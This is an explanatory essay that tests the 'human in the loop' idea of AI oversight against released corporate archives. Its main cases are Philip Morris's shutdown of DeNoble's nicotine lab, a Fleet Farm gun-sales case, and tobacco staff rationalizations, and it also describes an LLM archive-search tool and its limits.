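# Why having humans at every step fails to guarantee oversight of a harmful system

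## What a human in the loop is meant to do, and what company archives can show

A human in the loop is a person who must review or approve a system's output before it takes effect. For example, a clerk may have to confirm a loan refusal drafted by software, or a doctor may have to sign a decision it proposed. Developers and regulators often present this as a safeguard for artificial intelligence (AI), and European Union law already requires human oversight of some AI systems. The arrangement relies on the intuitive assumption that if a person takes part in every step, someone will notice serious harm and stop it.

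We can test that assumption without any AI. People made every decision at the companies that sold cigarettes, opioids and weedkillers. Lawsuits have since forced some of these companies to publish millions of internal records, so outsiders can now read what staff knew, whom they told and what happened as a result. Such a company can be a harmful system, meaning an organization, a machine or a mix of both that causes serious harm in its normal operation, whether or not anyone in it intends the harm.

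### What the person is there to do

The phrase "human in the loop" covers very different jobs. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) separates a human in the loop, who takes an active part while the system runs, from a human on the loop, who supervises and steps in only when necessary. To examine what the person's answer can change, the paper models the system as a computation that pauses at certain points to consult the person. Computability theorists call such an outside source an oracle. A consultation counts as a "real query" only if different answers leave the machine with different possible outputs, and the option to abort does not count.

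A car's route planner can involve the driver in three ways. If it shows the driver one route to accept or reject, it makes no real queries, because the route depends on the machine alone. Chiodo and colleagues call this trivial monitoring. If the planner offers several routes and the driver picks one, there is a single real query at the end, an "endpoint action". In an "involved interaction", the driver and planner go back and forth over when to leave and where to stop, so the driver shapes the result throughout and the number of real queries has no limit fixed in advance.

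A company could describe any of these as having a human in the loop. Many ordinary jobs resemble the first. For example, a cashier can complete or refuse a sale but cannot redesign the product. Chiodo and colleagues think trivial monitoring may be especially vulnerable to fatigue, automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly) and people who lack the courage or perceived authority to stop the system.

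Oversight is the ability to learn what a system is doing, judge it, and change or stop it, so a person's presence is not enough. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) use the word more narrowly, for governance and for review after the fact. They use "control" for operational measures, before or during use, that prevent failures. But they add that oversight can prevent harm only if it can trigger some form of control. In practice this is much the same as the broader definition, because a reviewer who finds a fault and cannot get anyone to act on it has prevented nothing. Where designers include a person only to meet a formal requirement, Manheim and Homewood write, the result is "a veneer of human oversight" on an automated process. The person may even make matters worse by taking the blame while the faulty system stays in use, a role the researcher Madeleine Elish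 named the "moral crumple zone".

What would a real check need, then? Chiodo and colleagues borrow their standard from a 2024 paper by Sterz and colleagues, which gives four conditions. The overseer must understand the system, have the self-control to act on their own judgment, have the power to intervene, and share the aims of the oversight. For somebody with a job and a boss, this comes down to four practical needs:

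1. information about the harm;
2. the competence to interpret that information, and the time to do it;
3. stop authority, which is the recognized power to halt an action without first persuading those who want it to proceed;
4. freedom to use that authority without ruin.

A person may meet all four conditions and still not act as a check because they prefer to make the sale. This is why Sterz and colleagues include the overseer's aims.

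Adding reviewers does little to make up for missing information. Manheim and Homewood point out that further review helps when reviewers miss a mistake because they are fallible, but not when they lack the understanding to find that type of failure at all. Approval from ten people who have never seen the injury data is about as useful as approval from one. Some processes also run too fast for any human check. Nobody can supervise a car's fuel injection as it happens, so engineers have to set its limits beforehand.

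How an employer treats people who object largely determines how much courage an objection takes, so the last need shouldn't be mistaken for a matter of character. Chiodo and colleagues seem a little unfair to the human when they list "lacking courage" among the failures of the human component, next to fatigue and cognitive bias.

### Why a company is a fair test

A small case from the newest of the public archives shows that some of these needs can be met without the others. In August 2026 the University of California, San Francisco, released 694 internal records of Fleet Farm, a chain of 50 stores in the American Midwest that sells guns and other goods. Minnesota's attorney general had sued the chain over sales to "straw buyers", people who purchase guns on behalf of someone else. UCSF (2026) reports that a customer named Jerome Horton bought three pistols on July 31, 2021. An employee,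 Cory Klebs, then told one of the company's firearms compliance staff that Horton had bought six pistols in just over a week. Klebs documented this with two federal forms and asked whether Fleet Farm should stop selling to Horton, but no one responded. The company completed 11 more sales to Horton before federal agents identified him as a straw buyer that October. Later that year it used Klebs's forms to train staff, as "pretty obvious" examples of suspicious purchases.

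Someone fired one of the July 31 pistols in a shootout at a St. Paul bar, where one person died and 14 bystanders suffered injuries. Klebs raised the alarm after that purchase, so an answer would not have kept that particular gun from Horton. It could have prevented the 11 sales that followed. (The account comes from an archive working in partnership with the office that sued, though the underlying records are open to anyone. Fleet Farm settled in February 2026, with a $1 million penalty and changes to its sales policy.)

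Klebs had the information and the competence to understand it, but apparently lacked the authority to order a stop, or there would have been no need to ask. The compliance employee presumably had that authority, or could quickly reach someone who did, but did not reply. These are different failures, and they raise two questions. The first is whether ordinary staff, whose main work is something else, act as a check when they come across harm. The second is whether reviewers appointed and paid by the company to look for harm act as a check. Later cases answer these questions differently, and a firm could do well on one and badly on the other. Seniority does not guarantee oversight either. Manheim and Homewood cite work by Cullen and Brennan showing that boards of directors, a company's highest overseers, cannot manage control, monitoring and oversight all at once.

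The distinction between an AI reviewer, who is outside the machine, and an employee, who is part of the company, depends on where one draws the system's boundary. Manheim and Homewood discuss a factory line with a human inspector at the end. This can be described as an automated process with a separate overseer or as a single system with a human in the loop, and they treat the choice as a decision for management. Similarly, a safety tester employed by an AI developer is part of the firm but not the model.

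A single company is enough to disprove the assumption that someone will notice and stop serious harm, if people there handled every step, some of them knew, and the harm still went on for years. The archives cannot show how often people fail, if only because companies that nobody sued left no comparable records.

### How the records came out

Most of the records are public because of discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant internal documents. A 1970 amendment to the rules for civil cases in US federal courts widened the scope of discovery. Some records also came out through leaks. *INDRA* (Akselrad and Proctor, 2026) mentions a 1981 leak from the Federal Trade Commission that revealed a 1969 memo by the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson containing the line "Doubt is our product".

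*The Role of the Once-confidential Industry Documents* (Walburn, 1999) reports that lawsuits by individual smokers in the 1980s yielded about 1.7 million pages of industry documents. Minnesota sued the cigarette makers in 1994. The companies fought the release of 39,000 documents up to the US Supreme Court, claiming attorney-client privilege, which keeps a client's communications with a lawyer confidential. They lost during the trial in 1998, the Associated Press reported in *Documents indicate tobacco lawyers researchers consulted*.

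Two settlements that year created a litigation archive, a public collection of company records released through lawsuits, settlements or court orders. Minnesota's settlement put millions of pages into depositories in Minnesota and in Guildford, England. The Master Settlement Agreement, between 46 states and the main cigarette makers, required the companies to post the documents online and keep the collection up to date until 2010. *Analysis of a tobacco vector and its actions in China* notes that Japan Tobacco was not a party and so was exempt from these requirements. According to *Open doorway to truth*, the two settlements had produced roughly 70 million pages a decade later. A federal racketeering judgment in 2006 added fifteen more years of disclosure, which ended in September 2021. R.J. Reynolds's document website gained 160,993 documents in 2000 but, according to Akselrad and Proctor,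 none in 2023 or 2024.

The largest public collection today is UCSF's Industry Documents Library. Its origins go back to 1994, when the university's librarians and Stanton Glantz, then a professor of medicine there, put about 10,000 pages from Brown & Williamson online. The tobacco holdings have since grown to 20 million documents, as Glantz recalls in *UCSF Makes Internal Firearm Industry Documents Public*. In *UCSF Industry Documents Library 2025 Year in Review*, the library's director, Kate Tasker, writes that the whole collection passed 26 million documents in 2025, including more than 6 million on opioids in a joint archive with Johns Hopkins University. Akselrad and Proctor put the total at about 150 million pages.

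More company records are becoming public. The collection on the e-cigarette maker Juul reached 4.9 million documents in February 2026, according to Glantz's *UCSF makes 60,000 more Juul documents public* (2026). Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid OxyContin, and the Sackler family, which owned it, must release over 30 million documents under a settlement that the Minnesota Attorney General's Office described in *Minnesota to receive $59M more in opioid settlement dollars* (2026). Other universities hold smaller or more specialized collections. Columbia and the City University of New York run Toxic Docs, with millions of pages on industrial poisons, and Harvard keeps an archive of internal Facebook documents. Coverage is very uneven, and for fossil fuels, Akselrad and Proctor write, scholars still have only tens of thousands of pages.

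### How far to trust them

Even an archive this large has gaps, some of which companies created on purpose. In October 1999 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, in *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc.*, ordered the parties to preserve all relevant records. Philip Morris employees failed to keep emails as the order and the company's own policy required. The court found this "astounding", imposed a $2.75 million sanction and barred at least 11 witnesses from testifying, according to the law firm K&L Gates's summary, *United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc.* (2004). But it declined to draw an adverse inference, the presumption that missing evidence would have hurt the party that lost it. In the final ruling of 2006, Judge Gladys Kessler wrote more bluntly of the industry as a whole that "They suppressed research, they destroyed documents", as quoted in IDM's *US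 Tobacco Ruling* (2006).

In a 1969 memo, Murray Senkus, the research director of R.J. Reynolds, told the legal department that the company would "promptly remove" research reports from its files once its defense against lawsuits required it. The memo shows an intention, but the Associated Press reported that nothing the Minnesota court heard on the day the memo came out suggested that anyone had acted on it.

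Other documents still exist, but researchers cannot read them. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*, a study of Philip Morris papers, describes a disorganized archive with many restricted files and says that tobacco companies often use legal privilege to avoid making internal documents public. On balance, these gaps probably make the companies look better than the full record would, and *Tobacco industry issues management organizations* calls its own findings conservative for that reason.

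Selection can also make companies look worse than they were. Opposing lawyers decide what to request in discovery and what to show a jury, and people seldom have grounds to sue over a product that a firm quietly dropped after a staff warning. A striking line can also mislead out of context. Toxic Docs displays notes from a 1969 Monsanto meeting about PCBs, industrial chemicals that were turning up throughout the environment. The notes include the phrase "sell the hell out of them", but as one of three options, alongside leaving the business and staying in it only for controlled uses. Anyone who saw the phrase alone would mistake an option for a policy. The phrase is damning because, according to Toxic Docs, Monsanto sold more PCBs over the next year and a half than ever before.

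*Transnational Tobacco Company Interests in Smokeless Tobacco in Europe* warns that the released tobacco papers may not represent everything inside the companies. The researchers found no documents showing sustained industry opposition to a 1992 ban on sales of snus, a smokeless tobacco. They think it unlikely, though possible, that such opposition took place but is missing from the collections. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report* cautions that the written record alone cannot prove that a company's presentations produced a given outcome. Similarly, a warning memo can show that someone knew of a problem, and perhaps that a manager received the memo, but it rarely shows why the manager did nothing.

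Akselrad and Proctor coin the word "eavescasting" for memos written with future discovery in mind, much as someone might speak for the benefit of a listener behind the door. By the 1970s, they write, cigarette makers had begun to realize that their papers might become public, so they required guarded language in memos and reports. Industry lawyers held seminars on "caution in writing". A private memo's claim that "smoking is an adult custom only" may therefore be feigned concern, meant for later readers.

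Proctor, a historian at Stanford, testifies as an expert witness for plaintiffs against cigarette manufacturers, and the paper discloses this stake. The idea is convenient for that side, because if every reassuring memo can be dismissed as eavescasting and every damning one accepted as candid, no memo can count in a company's favor. A charge of eavescasting therefore needs evidence from outside the memo, such as training materials on how to write, and such evidence exists for tobacco.

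Eavescasting makes it harder to tell from company archives whether insiders acted as a check. Staff trained to write cautiously will tend to raise doubts in person or not at all, so the lack of a written objection is poor evidence that nobody objected. A written warning that ran against the company's interest is stronger evidence, although its author may also have had a future court case in mind.

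### Searching the archives with a language model

Because nobody can read 150 million pages, INDRA, the platform that Akselrad and Proctor introduce in their paper, uses Anthropic's Claude language model to search UCSF's library, Toxic Docs and several other collections together. The model may retrieve evidence only from a set of documents the researcher selects. INDRA labels statements that rest on the model's earlier training or on inference, and a separate script that uses no language model checks each quotation against the scanned text. In the developers' own tests, INDRA fabricated none of 3,643 quotations. It attributed 0.5 to 0.6 percent of genuine quotations to the wrong document, compared with 5.1 to 9.2 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 working from the same files without the safeguards.

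The platform handles 500,000 tokens (small fragments of text) at a time, or roughly five scholarly books, out of some 400 billion. Akselrad and Proctor set this cap because the bare model's quotation accuracy fell from 96 to 61 percent as its working memory filled toward a million tokens. Researchers therefore have to choose which documents to include. A search for the "College of Tobacco Knowledge", an industry course in how to talk about smoking and health, returned 2,936 documents, which Akselrad and Proctor cut to 430 before asking their first question. INDRA can go through the rest in batches, but different search terms would produce a different set of documents and possibly a different answer. The model also rarely answers a complex question the same way twice, which they call the Heraclitus effect, and a loaded opening question biases the rest of a session, which they call the steppingstone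 dilemma.

For anyone judging what a company knew, the more serious weakness is what Akselrad and Proctor call the gullibility problem. In one test on Exxon's employee magazines, INDRA concluded that the company had treated climate as "an actively debated but taken-seriously physical phenomenon". But according to them, Exxon had been campaigning since the 1980s to undermine the scientific consensus on climate change. Checking quotations cannot catch such an error, because every quotation may be exact.

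## Philip Morris: a closed nicotine laboratory and a doubting workforce

Victor DeNoble, an experimental psychologist, ran an animal laboratory at Philip Morris from April 1980 until the company closed it in April 1984. About twenty years later, he testified for the US government in its fraud case against the cigarette makers. His *Written Direct Testimony of Victor J. DeNoble, II, Ph.D* describes what his rats did and names the managers who heard about it, usually with a date.

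He testified under subpoena and without pay, but he had something at stake because he earned his living by lecturing about drug addiction, mostly to schoolchildren. Internal reports and letters that the government showed him support much of his account, including the main results, the limits on who could read them and the later warnings from a company lawyer. The remarks he attributes to executives come from his memory.

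### The search for a nicotine that spared the heart

William Dunn, who managed psychology research at Philip Morris, called DeNoble in Minnesota, where he had been studying how drugs affect behavior, and offered him a laboratory. The company wanted a nicotine analogue, a slightly altered molecule that would keep nicotine's rewarding effect on the brain without speeding up the heart and narrowing the blood vessels. A manufacturer could then replace the nicotine in tobacco and sell a "safer" cigarette that people would still want to smoke. DeNoble accepted because he thought a tobacco company was asking him "to do something to make the product safer". He had the aims one would want in an overseer, but the company hired him to help develop a product.

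Chemists elsewhere in the company made the analogues, and DeNoble's group tested several hundred of them. Leo Abood, a University of Rochester biochemist who consulted for Philip Morris, used guinea pig intestine to predict whether a compound would affect the heart and circulation. If a compound looked safe in this test and still acted on the brain, DeNoble's group gave it to rats. One good candidate emerged, 2'-methylnicotine. DeNoble recalls that rats took it as if it were nicotine. An August 1981 report confirms that the test was under way, but he has not found the results in any of the old reports he has seen since.

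To compare analogues with nicotine, the group had to measure nicotine's own effects. In the main test, a rat had two levers. One did nothing, and the other started a pump that sent a drug solution into a vein. A drug counts as a reinforcer if rats press more often to get it and keep doing so. Outside researchers had already published at least three such studies of nicotine, but they had used food to get the animals pressing, so it was hard to tell whether the rats were pressing for the nicotine. DeNoble's group used no food and delivered each dose in 3 to 4 seconds instead of 11 to 13. The rats pressed for nicotine, and they pressed more often when each press delivered less of it.

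The group then used two blocking drugs, which showed that the reward came from nicotine's action in the brain. Rats given mecamylamine, which blocks nicotine's effects in the brain, did not take nicotine, while rats given hexamethonium, which blocks its effects only in the rest of the body, kept pressing.

These results were modest. The study used 18 rats, and they worked less hard for nicotine than rats do for cocaine or amphetamine. Rats don't work very hard for alcohol either, so we can infer little about people from this. DeNoble himself told senior managers in memos that a drug can be a reinforcer without being addictive. His colleague Paul Mele showed that rats developed tolerance to nicotine, so they needed higher doses over time for the same effect. But when the group stopped giving nicotine to rats that had received it regularly, their behavior did not change, which suggested that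 they were not physically dependent.

DeNoble testified that the withdrawal experiment was the only one management encouraged him to publish. His manager, Jim Charles, called it "Most important for PM and the industry" in a March 1983 memo recommending DeNoble for promotion. The experiment mattered to the company because its result on dependence supported the claim that nicotine was not addictive. According to *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*, Philip Morris was still making that claim in 1994, using a traditional definition of addiction that required intoxication, dependence and tolerance. The company's laboratory had also produced evidence of tolerance, which weakened the claim, and management refused permission to publish that study.

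From late 1981 the group also studied acetaldehyde, another component of cigarette smoke, at first under the code name E-44. Rats kept pressing a lever for combined doses of nicotine and acetaldehyde that were too small to work separately. In January 1982 DeNoble presented this finding to executives from the New York head office. By his account, they discussed whether they could use the most reinforcing ratio in a product to be sold first in South America. Osdene, the research director, later told him that the New York office wanted to know the best ratio, and preliminary data suggested one to one. A colleague also found that the levels of the two chemicals in existing brands predicted their sales.

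DeNoble did not know of any commercial cigarette in which Philip Morris used these findings. But the episode makes it harder to see him simply as a scientist at odds with his employer. That same January he sketched a cigarette filter that would have let a manufacturer adjust acetaldehyde, nicotine analogues and flavorings, while removing some other compounds from the smoke. Another company scientist thought the filter might reduce carcinogens. The whole program was meant to produce a less harmful cigarette that people would find just as rewarding.

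### Who heard the results

Everyone above DeNoble in the research department knew about the work. He talked with Dunn and Charles daily and met Thomas Osdene about once a week. A wider team briefed senior research managers roughly every six weeks. Executives from New York heard him in January 1982 and again at headquarters later that year.

Scientists at DeNoble's own level knew very little about his work. For about the first two years, Dunn and Osdene forbade him to discuss the animal research with colleagues outside the project. The animals arrived at night or very early in the morning. Others in the building knew that there were rats, DeNoble said, but "people didn't ask". Management later allowed him to give annual talks like everyone else, but restricted what he could cover. Only directors, more senior managers and some executives in New York could get copies of his reports. Charles's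 promotion memo confirms the restriction and gives the "sensitive nature" of the assignment as the reason.

The people with power had access to the information, but secrecy kept it from colleagues who might otherwise have checked the results, repeated them, asked awkward questions or objected.

DeNoble's managers could do more. They could approve papers and argue with the New York office, and they initially let his most important paper through. He does not mention any of them objecting to the orders that followed, though they may have objected out of his hearing. The executives had the most power. They could have spent more on the analogue or changed what the company told smokers about nicotine.

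The only question DeNoble recalls from the 1982 New York meeting came from Ross Millhiser, whom he believed to be president or chief executive of Philip Morris USA. Millhiser asked why he should "risk a billion dollar industry on rats pressing a lever". The question was reasonable, given that the experiment used 18 rats, but if Millhiser doubted the result, publication would have let other scientists look for flaws.

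Early in 1983, several lawyers arrived at the laboratory and spent about six months reviewing and copying its documents. Charles and Osdene explained that the industry faced a threat of litigation.

That November, Shep Pollack, who DeNoble thought was then president of Philip Morris USA, came to watch the rats with Fred Newman, a senior company lawyer. According to DeNoble, Pollack asked whether the demonstration meant that nicotine was addicting, and Newman told DeNoble not to answer. Newman then asked whether a government agency would use the same test. DeNoble replied that the National Institute on Drug Abuse would use exactly this procedure to show that people might abuse a drug. "Dammit, you've made us into a pharmaceutical company!" Newman said, and all but pulled Pollack out of the room.

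If DeNoble remembers this correctly, Pollack, the head of the company, asked the person best able to answer the right question, and a lawyer stopped that person from answering. Pollack could have asked again the next day. He also already had relevant information, because he had attended the acetaldehyde presentation almost two years earlier.

### Closing the laboratory

DeNoble submitted the paper on nicotine and lever pressing for company approval in the fall of 1982, and he believed that his managers, the research directors and the legal department in New York all reviewed it. In January 1983, after the full review process, Philip Morris let him send it to the journal *Psychopharmacology* and present the work at a meeting of the American Psychological Association. The journal's reviewers accepted it for the September issue. In July, Charles and Osdene told him to withdraw it, and management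 also canceled the presentation. As far as DeNoble remembers, Charles explained that the work was sensitive, that New York thought the timing was wrong and that the company would try to publish it later.

A few people outside Philip Morris had seen the finding, but the paper was not theirs to publish. DeNoble had sent a draft to Jack Henningfield, a scientist he knew from Minnesota, and the journal had obtained reviews of the paper.

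In September 1983 management considered moving the work out of the Richmond laboratory by sending DeNoble's group to a company laboratory in Switzerland, setting it up at a university, or firing the scientists and rehiring them as outside contractors. DeNoble heard that the company feared people would misinterpret the acetaldehyde research if it got out. None of these plans went ahead, and in January 1984 managers told him to expand.

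At three in the afternoon on April 5, 1984, Charles called DeNoble to his office, praised the group's work and told him that Philip Morris was ending animal research immediately. He ordered DeNoble to switch off the equipment, stop all experiments and kill the rats, and DeNoble did so. The company deactivated the group's passes, so they could not get back in the next day. When DeNoble returned the following week to open a safe, the equipment, cages and data were gone.

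Management gave him a choice of a much lesser job, a cash settlement or his salary while he looked for other work. He stayed on the payroll and found a new job within a week or two. The company treated him fairly generously, given that it had just dismantled his laboratory. The more lasting constraint was a secrecy agreement he had signed when he joined, which had no end date.

In 1985 DeNoble asked for permission to publish, and Osdene refused. The next year DeNoble and Mele went ahead anyway. DeNoble understood that companies often hold back research to protect a product or secure a patent, but he thought Philip Morris was withholding this work "simply because the company didn't like what it said". His description fits suppressed research, meaning internal findings that an organization stops, restricts, rewrites or withholds because of what they show.

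Mele and DeNoble presented the tolerance results at a scientific meeting in St. Louis. In April 1986 Eric Taussig, a company lawyer, wrote to DeNoble that he had broken his agreement. Mele and DeNoble spoke at another meeting in August, and Taussig threatened action over any further breach in a second letter. DeNoble called to warn Taussig that two more papers were already with a journal. DeNoble said that Taussig responded angrily and that his own reaction was "Fear, and lots of it." One paper, on where nicotine acts in the brain, had already gone to press. DeNoble withdrew the lever-pressing paper for the second time, and no journal had published it by the time he testified to Congress in 1994. He had kept largely quiet until that year, when he also spoke to federal regulators.

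It is hard to say how much the missing paper mattered. The US surgeon general, the government's chief public health official, declared nicotine addictive in 1988 without it. Publication in 1983 would have given outside scientists cleaner evidence five years earlier. That evidence would have been especially awkward for Philip Morris in court because it came from the company's own laboratory.

### The company's account and the court's findings

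Most of the reasons management gave DeNoble are known from his own account. He said management told him it closed the laboratory because his work conflicted with the industry's position in litigation. Other documents make this plausible. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* quotes a memo from the Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade association, which called the claim of addiction "the most potent weapon a prosecuting attorney can have". A company could not easily argue that someone had freely chosen to smoke if that person was addicted.

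In the mid-1990s, internal Philip Morris papers also made the scientific argument that nicotine was one of several causes of smoking, along with psychological and social ones. A 1996 paper concluded that calling nicotine addictive might be good public health but did not appear to be good science. The argument had some merit, since many addiction researchers now agree that social and environmental cues matter a great deal. But it fits badly with the company's research in the early 1980s. DeNoble testified that he never heard anyone at Philip Morris seriously challenge the premise that people smoke mainly for nicotine's effect on the brain, and the analogue program would have made little sense without that premise.

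The company's lawyers contested the wider charge that cigarette makers had agreed not to compete by advertising safer products. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial Proceedings* (2004) records the cross-examination of William Farone, a former Philip Morris scientist who testified for the government. Dan Webb, representing Philip Morris, suggested two other reasons for the lack of health claims: federal guidelines limited cigarette advertising, and companies feared that such claims would lead the Food and Drug Administration to regulate them. Farone agreed that he had joined conversations at Philip Morris about that fear, but considered it separate from the alleged agreement. Webb also brought up Premier, a cigarette that heated tobacco instead of burning it, which R.J. Reynolds had developed in the 1980s and sold in a test market.

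In August 2006, Kessler (2006) held in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* that the companies had carried out a scheme to defraud smokers in "most, but not all" of the areas the government alleged. Blackstone Today's *DOJ's RICO Win Against Tobacco* (2009) reproduces her finding that, over about fifty years, different companies at different times "suppressed, concealed, and terminated scientific research" to maintain their public positions, protect themselves in lawsuits and avoid regulation. Her finding closely matches the explanation DeNoble said he received in 1984, although it covers the whole industry and does not assign each act to a particular firm.

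Kessler also wrote that the lawyers had "played an absolutely central role" in creating and running the scheme, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*. Lawyers appear repeatedly in DeNoble's story, copying files, blocking an answer and threatening a former employee. A company's legal department can be an important internal check because it has access to sensitive records and executives listen to it. At Philip Morris, it seems to have worked mainly to protect the company from the findings.

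The government failed to prove that the companies had deliberately chosen not to market less hazardous cigarettes, an allegation that bears directly on the analogue program. At the end of his testimony, DeNoble had been asked whether he still believed that Philip Morris had been committed to a product that was easier on the heart. He answered "Absolutely not," explaining that the company had abandoned research that was making progress. The closure shows that Philip Morris gave up a promising line of work, but not that it had a product ready to sell and decided against it. A single molecule tested in rats was a long way from a cigarette.

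Philip Morris and its parent company, Altria, said they would appeal, calling the ruling "not supported by the law or the evidence presented at trial". The cigarette makers had argued that their conduct was sometimes questionable but never fraudulent, and that it had improved significantly. According to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, three appeal judges unanimously upheld the finding of liability and almost all of the remedies in May 2009. Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris* (2011) notes that the Supreme Court declined to hear appeals from either side in June 2010.

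The sanctions were fairly mild. An appeals court had already barred the government from claiming $280 billion in past profits, because the racketeering law it was using could only stop present or future fraud. Kessler ordered the companies to publish corrective statements and to stop describing cigarettes as "light" or "mild". An outside authority did eventually judge the suppression of research, but only 22 years after the laboratory closed, and it could do little about the harm already done.

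### What the rest of the staff learned about smoking

Most employees at Philip Morris presumably never heard of DeNoble's rats. That can explain why they did not protest about the laboratory, but not why they kept making and selling cigarettes. In Kessler's account, the surgeon general's 1964 report already represented a scientific consensus that smoking causes disease. Anyone who read a newspaper could have known this. But many staff also got information from the industry itself.

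From 1975 to 1988 the Tobacco Institute ran 16 conferences called the College of Tobacco Knowledge, typically in hotels around Washington. Hundreds of people attended, and Akselrad and Proctor, using INDRA, found that most came from R.J. Reynolds, Lorillard and Philip Morris. Others worked for wholesalers, retailers, law firms, farming organizations and suppliers such as Eastman Kodak, which made filter material. The conferences trained attendees to talk about cancer, statistics, taxes and smokers' rights, and gave them mock diplomas.

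The college taught that "the question of smoking and health is still a question" and that statistics could not prove a cause. Philip Morris told its own employees much the same in a 1979 staff manual, which had a section headed "Smoking and Health—The Open Question". Within a year or so DeNoble was setting up a laboratory in Richmond to find a substitute for nicotine that would do less damage to the heart.

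The college's "dean", Walker Merryman of the Tobacco Institute, also told the last class that what they heard there should stay there, and that under attack one should not "give the enemy your order of battle". Akselrad and Proctor take this as evidence that the college taught people to hide the truth. The secrecy alone is weak evidence, because any trade association might ask people at a media training course to keep its tactics private. The more serious problem is that, more than twenty years after the surgeon general's report, the industry was still teaching its staff and allies to call the link between smoking and cancer an open question.

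It is hard to know how many employees believed what they were taught in the course on defending cigarettes, since some may have learned only what to say. DeNoble needed the freedom to publish, and his colleagues down the corridor needed information. But giving more health research to an employee who accepted the course's lesson that such research is propaganda may achieve very little.

### A workforce that doubted its managers

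Earlier in the 1990s, Philip Morris's chief executive, Geoff Bible, had summed up the company's attitude as "If you're right, and you fight, you win!" By the end of the decade, under pressure from lawsuits and public hostility, management wanted to present Philip Morris as a responsible company. It considered employees its best ambassadors, so it hired consultants to find out what they thought. *What Is Our Story?* (McDaniel and Malone, 2015) examines how staff responded to the new message, using 200 internal documents, most of them from 1999 to 2002.

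In a 1998 survey, staff at Philip Morris USA rated statements from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("absolutely"). Management treated an average of 3.8 or more as a strength and 3.2 or less as a weakness.

| Statement | Average score |
|---|---|
| The company is socially responsible | 3.8 |
| The company is ethical | 3.7 |
| Senior management is ethical | 3.6 |
| The company is honest | 3.4 |
| The company keeps to the highest standards of ethics and integrity | 3.3 |
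| Senior management is trustworthy | 3.2 |
| Senior management is believable | 3.1 |
| When senior management says something, you can believe it's true | 2.8 |
| Morale in the company is good | 2.3 |

Staff thought better of the company than of the people running it. Social responsibility was the only one of these items that scored high enough for management to count it as a strength. We can't tell from the scores how many employees had doubts about cigarettes, because an average can hide sharp disagreement and none of the statements mentions smoking or disease.

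The later documents suggest that much of the doubt concerned the company's new message about smoking. After decades of denial, Philip Morris acknowledged in 2000 that smoking causes disease and that nicotine is addictive. It told employees that its views had "evolved". McDaniel and Malone call this false because the company had recognized the danger for about fifty years. In 2001, a corporate responsibility task force found that employees had trouble reconciling the old and new positions and asked, "how did we get from there to here?"

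When Philip Morris tested an advertisement explaining that light cigarettes were no safer than others, most members of the employee focus groups objected to it, some because it might hurt sales. One asked, "Why are you trying to get rid of our customers?" In 2002 a consultant interviewed 25 senior employees, and some reported that lower-level staff doubted the new emphasis on responsibility or worried that preventing youth smoking would put the company out of business. Employees can distrust their managers and still want the harmful business to continue. Some at Philip Morris were troubled because management seemed to be giving in to its critics.

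Others took the new message seriously and proposed ways to act on it. Philip Morris USA had set up a youth smoking prevention department in April 1998 under Carolyn Levy, previously a senior vice president for marketing and sales information. (DeNoble mentions a scientist of the same name, quite possibly the same person, who tested nicotine analogues on rats before he arrived.) The department invited employees to suggest ways to reduce youth smoking and offered $250 and a plaque for any idea it used. Between 1999 and 2002 it received between 180 and 240 ideas and gave three awards. The winners suggested:

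- sponsoring a television documentary called "Raising Resilient Children";
- advertising a school program on life skills in an education newspaper;
- giving the department's materials to religious organizations.

Employees had also proposed that the company publicly support a national minimum smoking age of 21. Another proposal was to fine shops that sold cigarettes to minors and suspend their right to sell tobacco. Someone suggested that Philip Morris stop making cigarettes and shut its plants. The department rejected all of these ideas.

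Not every rejected idea was good. One would have had a local newspaper name the young people who missed out on a scholarship because they smoked. But the three winning ideas all involved educating people, and none would have directly restricted sales. The department labeled most of the rejected suggestions "currently out of scope", and McDaniel and Malone could not find out why. Perhaps it handled only education, and another department handled changes to the law. In that case someone could have passed the suggestion on, but the documents McDaniel and Malone found do not show that anyone did.

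This was internal dissent, meaning objections that staff raise inside an organization, even though the employees were politely answering an invitation. They could see without access to secret research that a higher minimum age might reduce youth smoking, and they apparently weren't afraid to suggest it, but they had no power over the company's answer.

### How managers explained the harm away

Senior staff have more influence, and many of them know more. Interviews at a rival company, British American Tobacco (BAT), suggest how such people can live with that knowledge. BAT hired a market research firm, Research International, to interview 12 of its head office staff in depth in December 1996. Fooks, Gilmore and colleagues (2012), in *The Limits of Corporate Social Responsibility*, compared Research International's reports with other BAT documents. They considered the interviews fairly candid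 because a professional code of confidentiality covered them.

The study uses an idea that the sociologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza developed to explain juvenile delinquency. Techniques of neutralization are standard ways of excusing harm to oneself, which allow a person to break a social rule without rejecting the rule. Sykes and Matza described five:

- **Denial of responsibility:** circumstances beyond my control caused the harm.
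- **Denial of injury:** the harm did not happen, or was smaller than people claim.
- **Denial of the victim:** the people harmed deserved it, or are too distant or vague to count.
- **Condemnation of the condemners:** my critics have bad motives or behave badly themselves.
- **Appeal to higher loyalties:** I owe more to some other group or principle.

The BAT interviews contain several of these techniques. Staff complained that people now treated mere "views" about smoking as facts, which cast doubt on the injury. They resented governments for treating tobacco more harshly than alcohol or cars, which turned attention to the critics. But they returned "again and again" to the argument that BAT sold a legal product. One compared smoking to dressmaking, another activity that no country had banned. Fooks and colleagues call this argument the defence of legality and add it to the list of techniques.

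This excuse is powerful because it is partly true. Cigarettes were legal, and governments had allowed them knowing a good deal about the danger. A manager could accept that smoking posed problems and still conclude that the decision belonged to somebody else. The argument looks weaker because tobacco companies had spent decades persuading governments not to act. Fooks and colleagues note that internal documents indicate the industry had understood since the 1950s that its product caused cancer, while publicly denying it.

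Identifying an argument as a neutralization shows what it could excuse, but judging whether it is false or insincere requires other evidence. Fooks and colleagues also apply the label to BAT's later public statements. They classify a call for governments to make "balanced decisions based on sound evidence" as condemnation of the condemners, though a company that sincerely wanted good evidence might write the same sentence.

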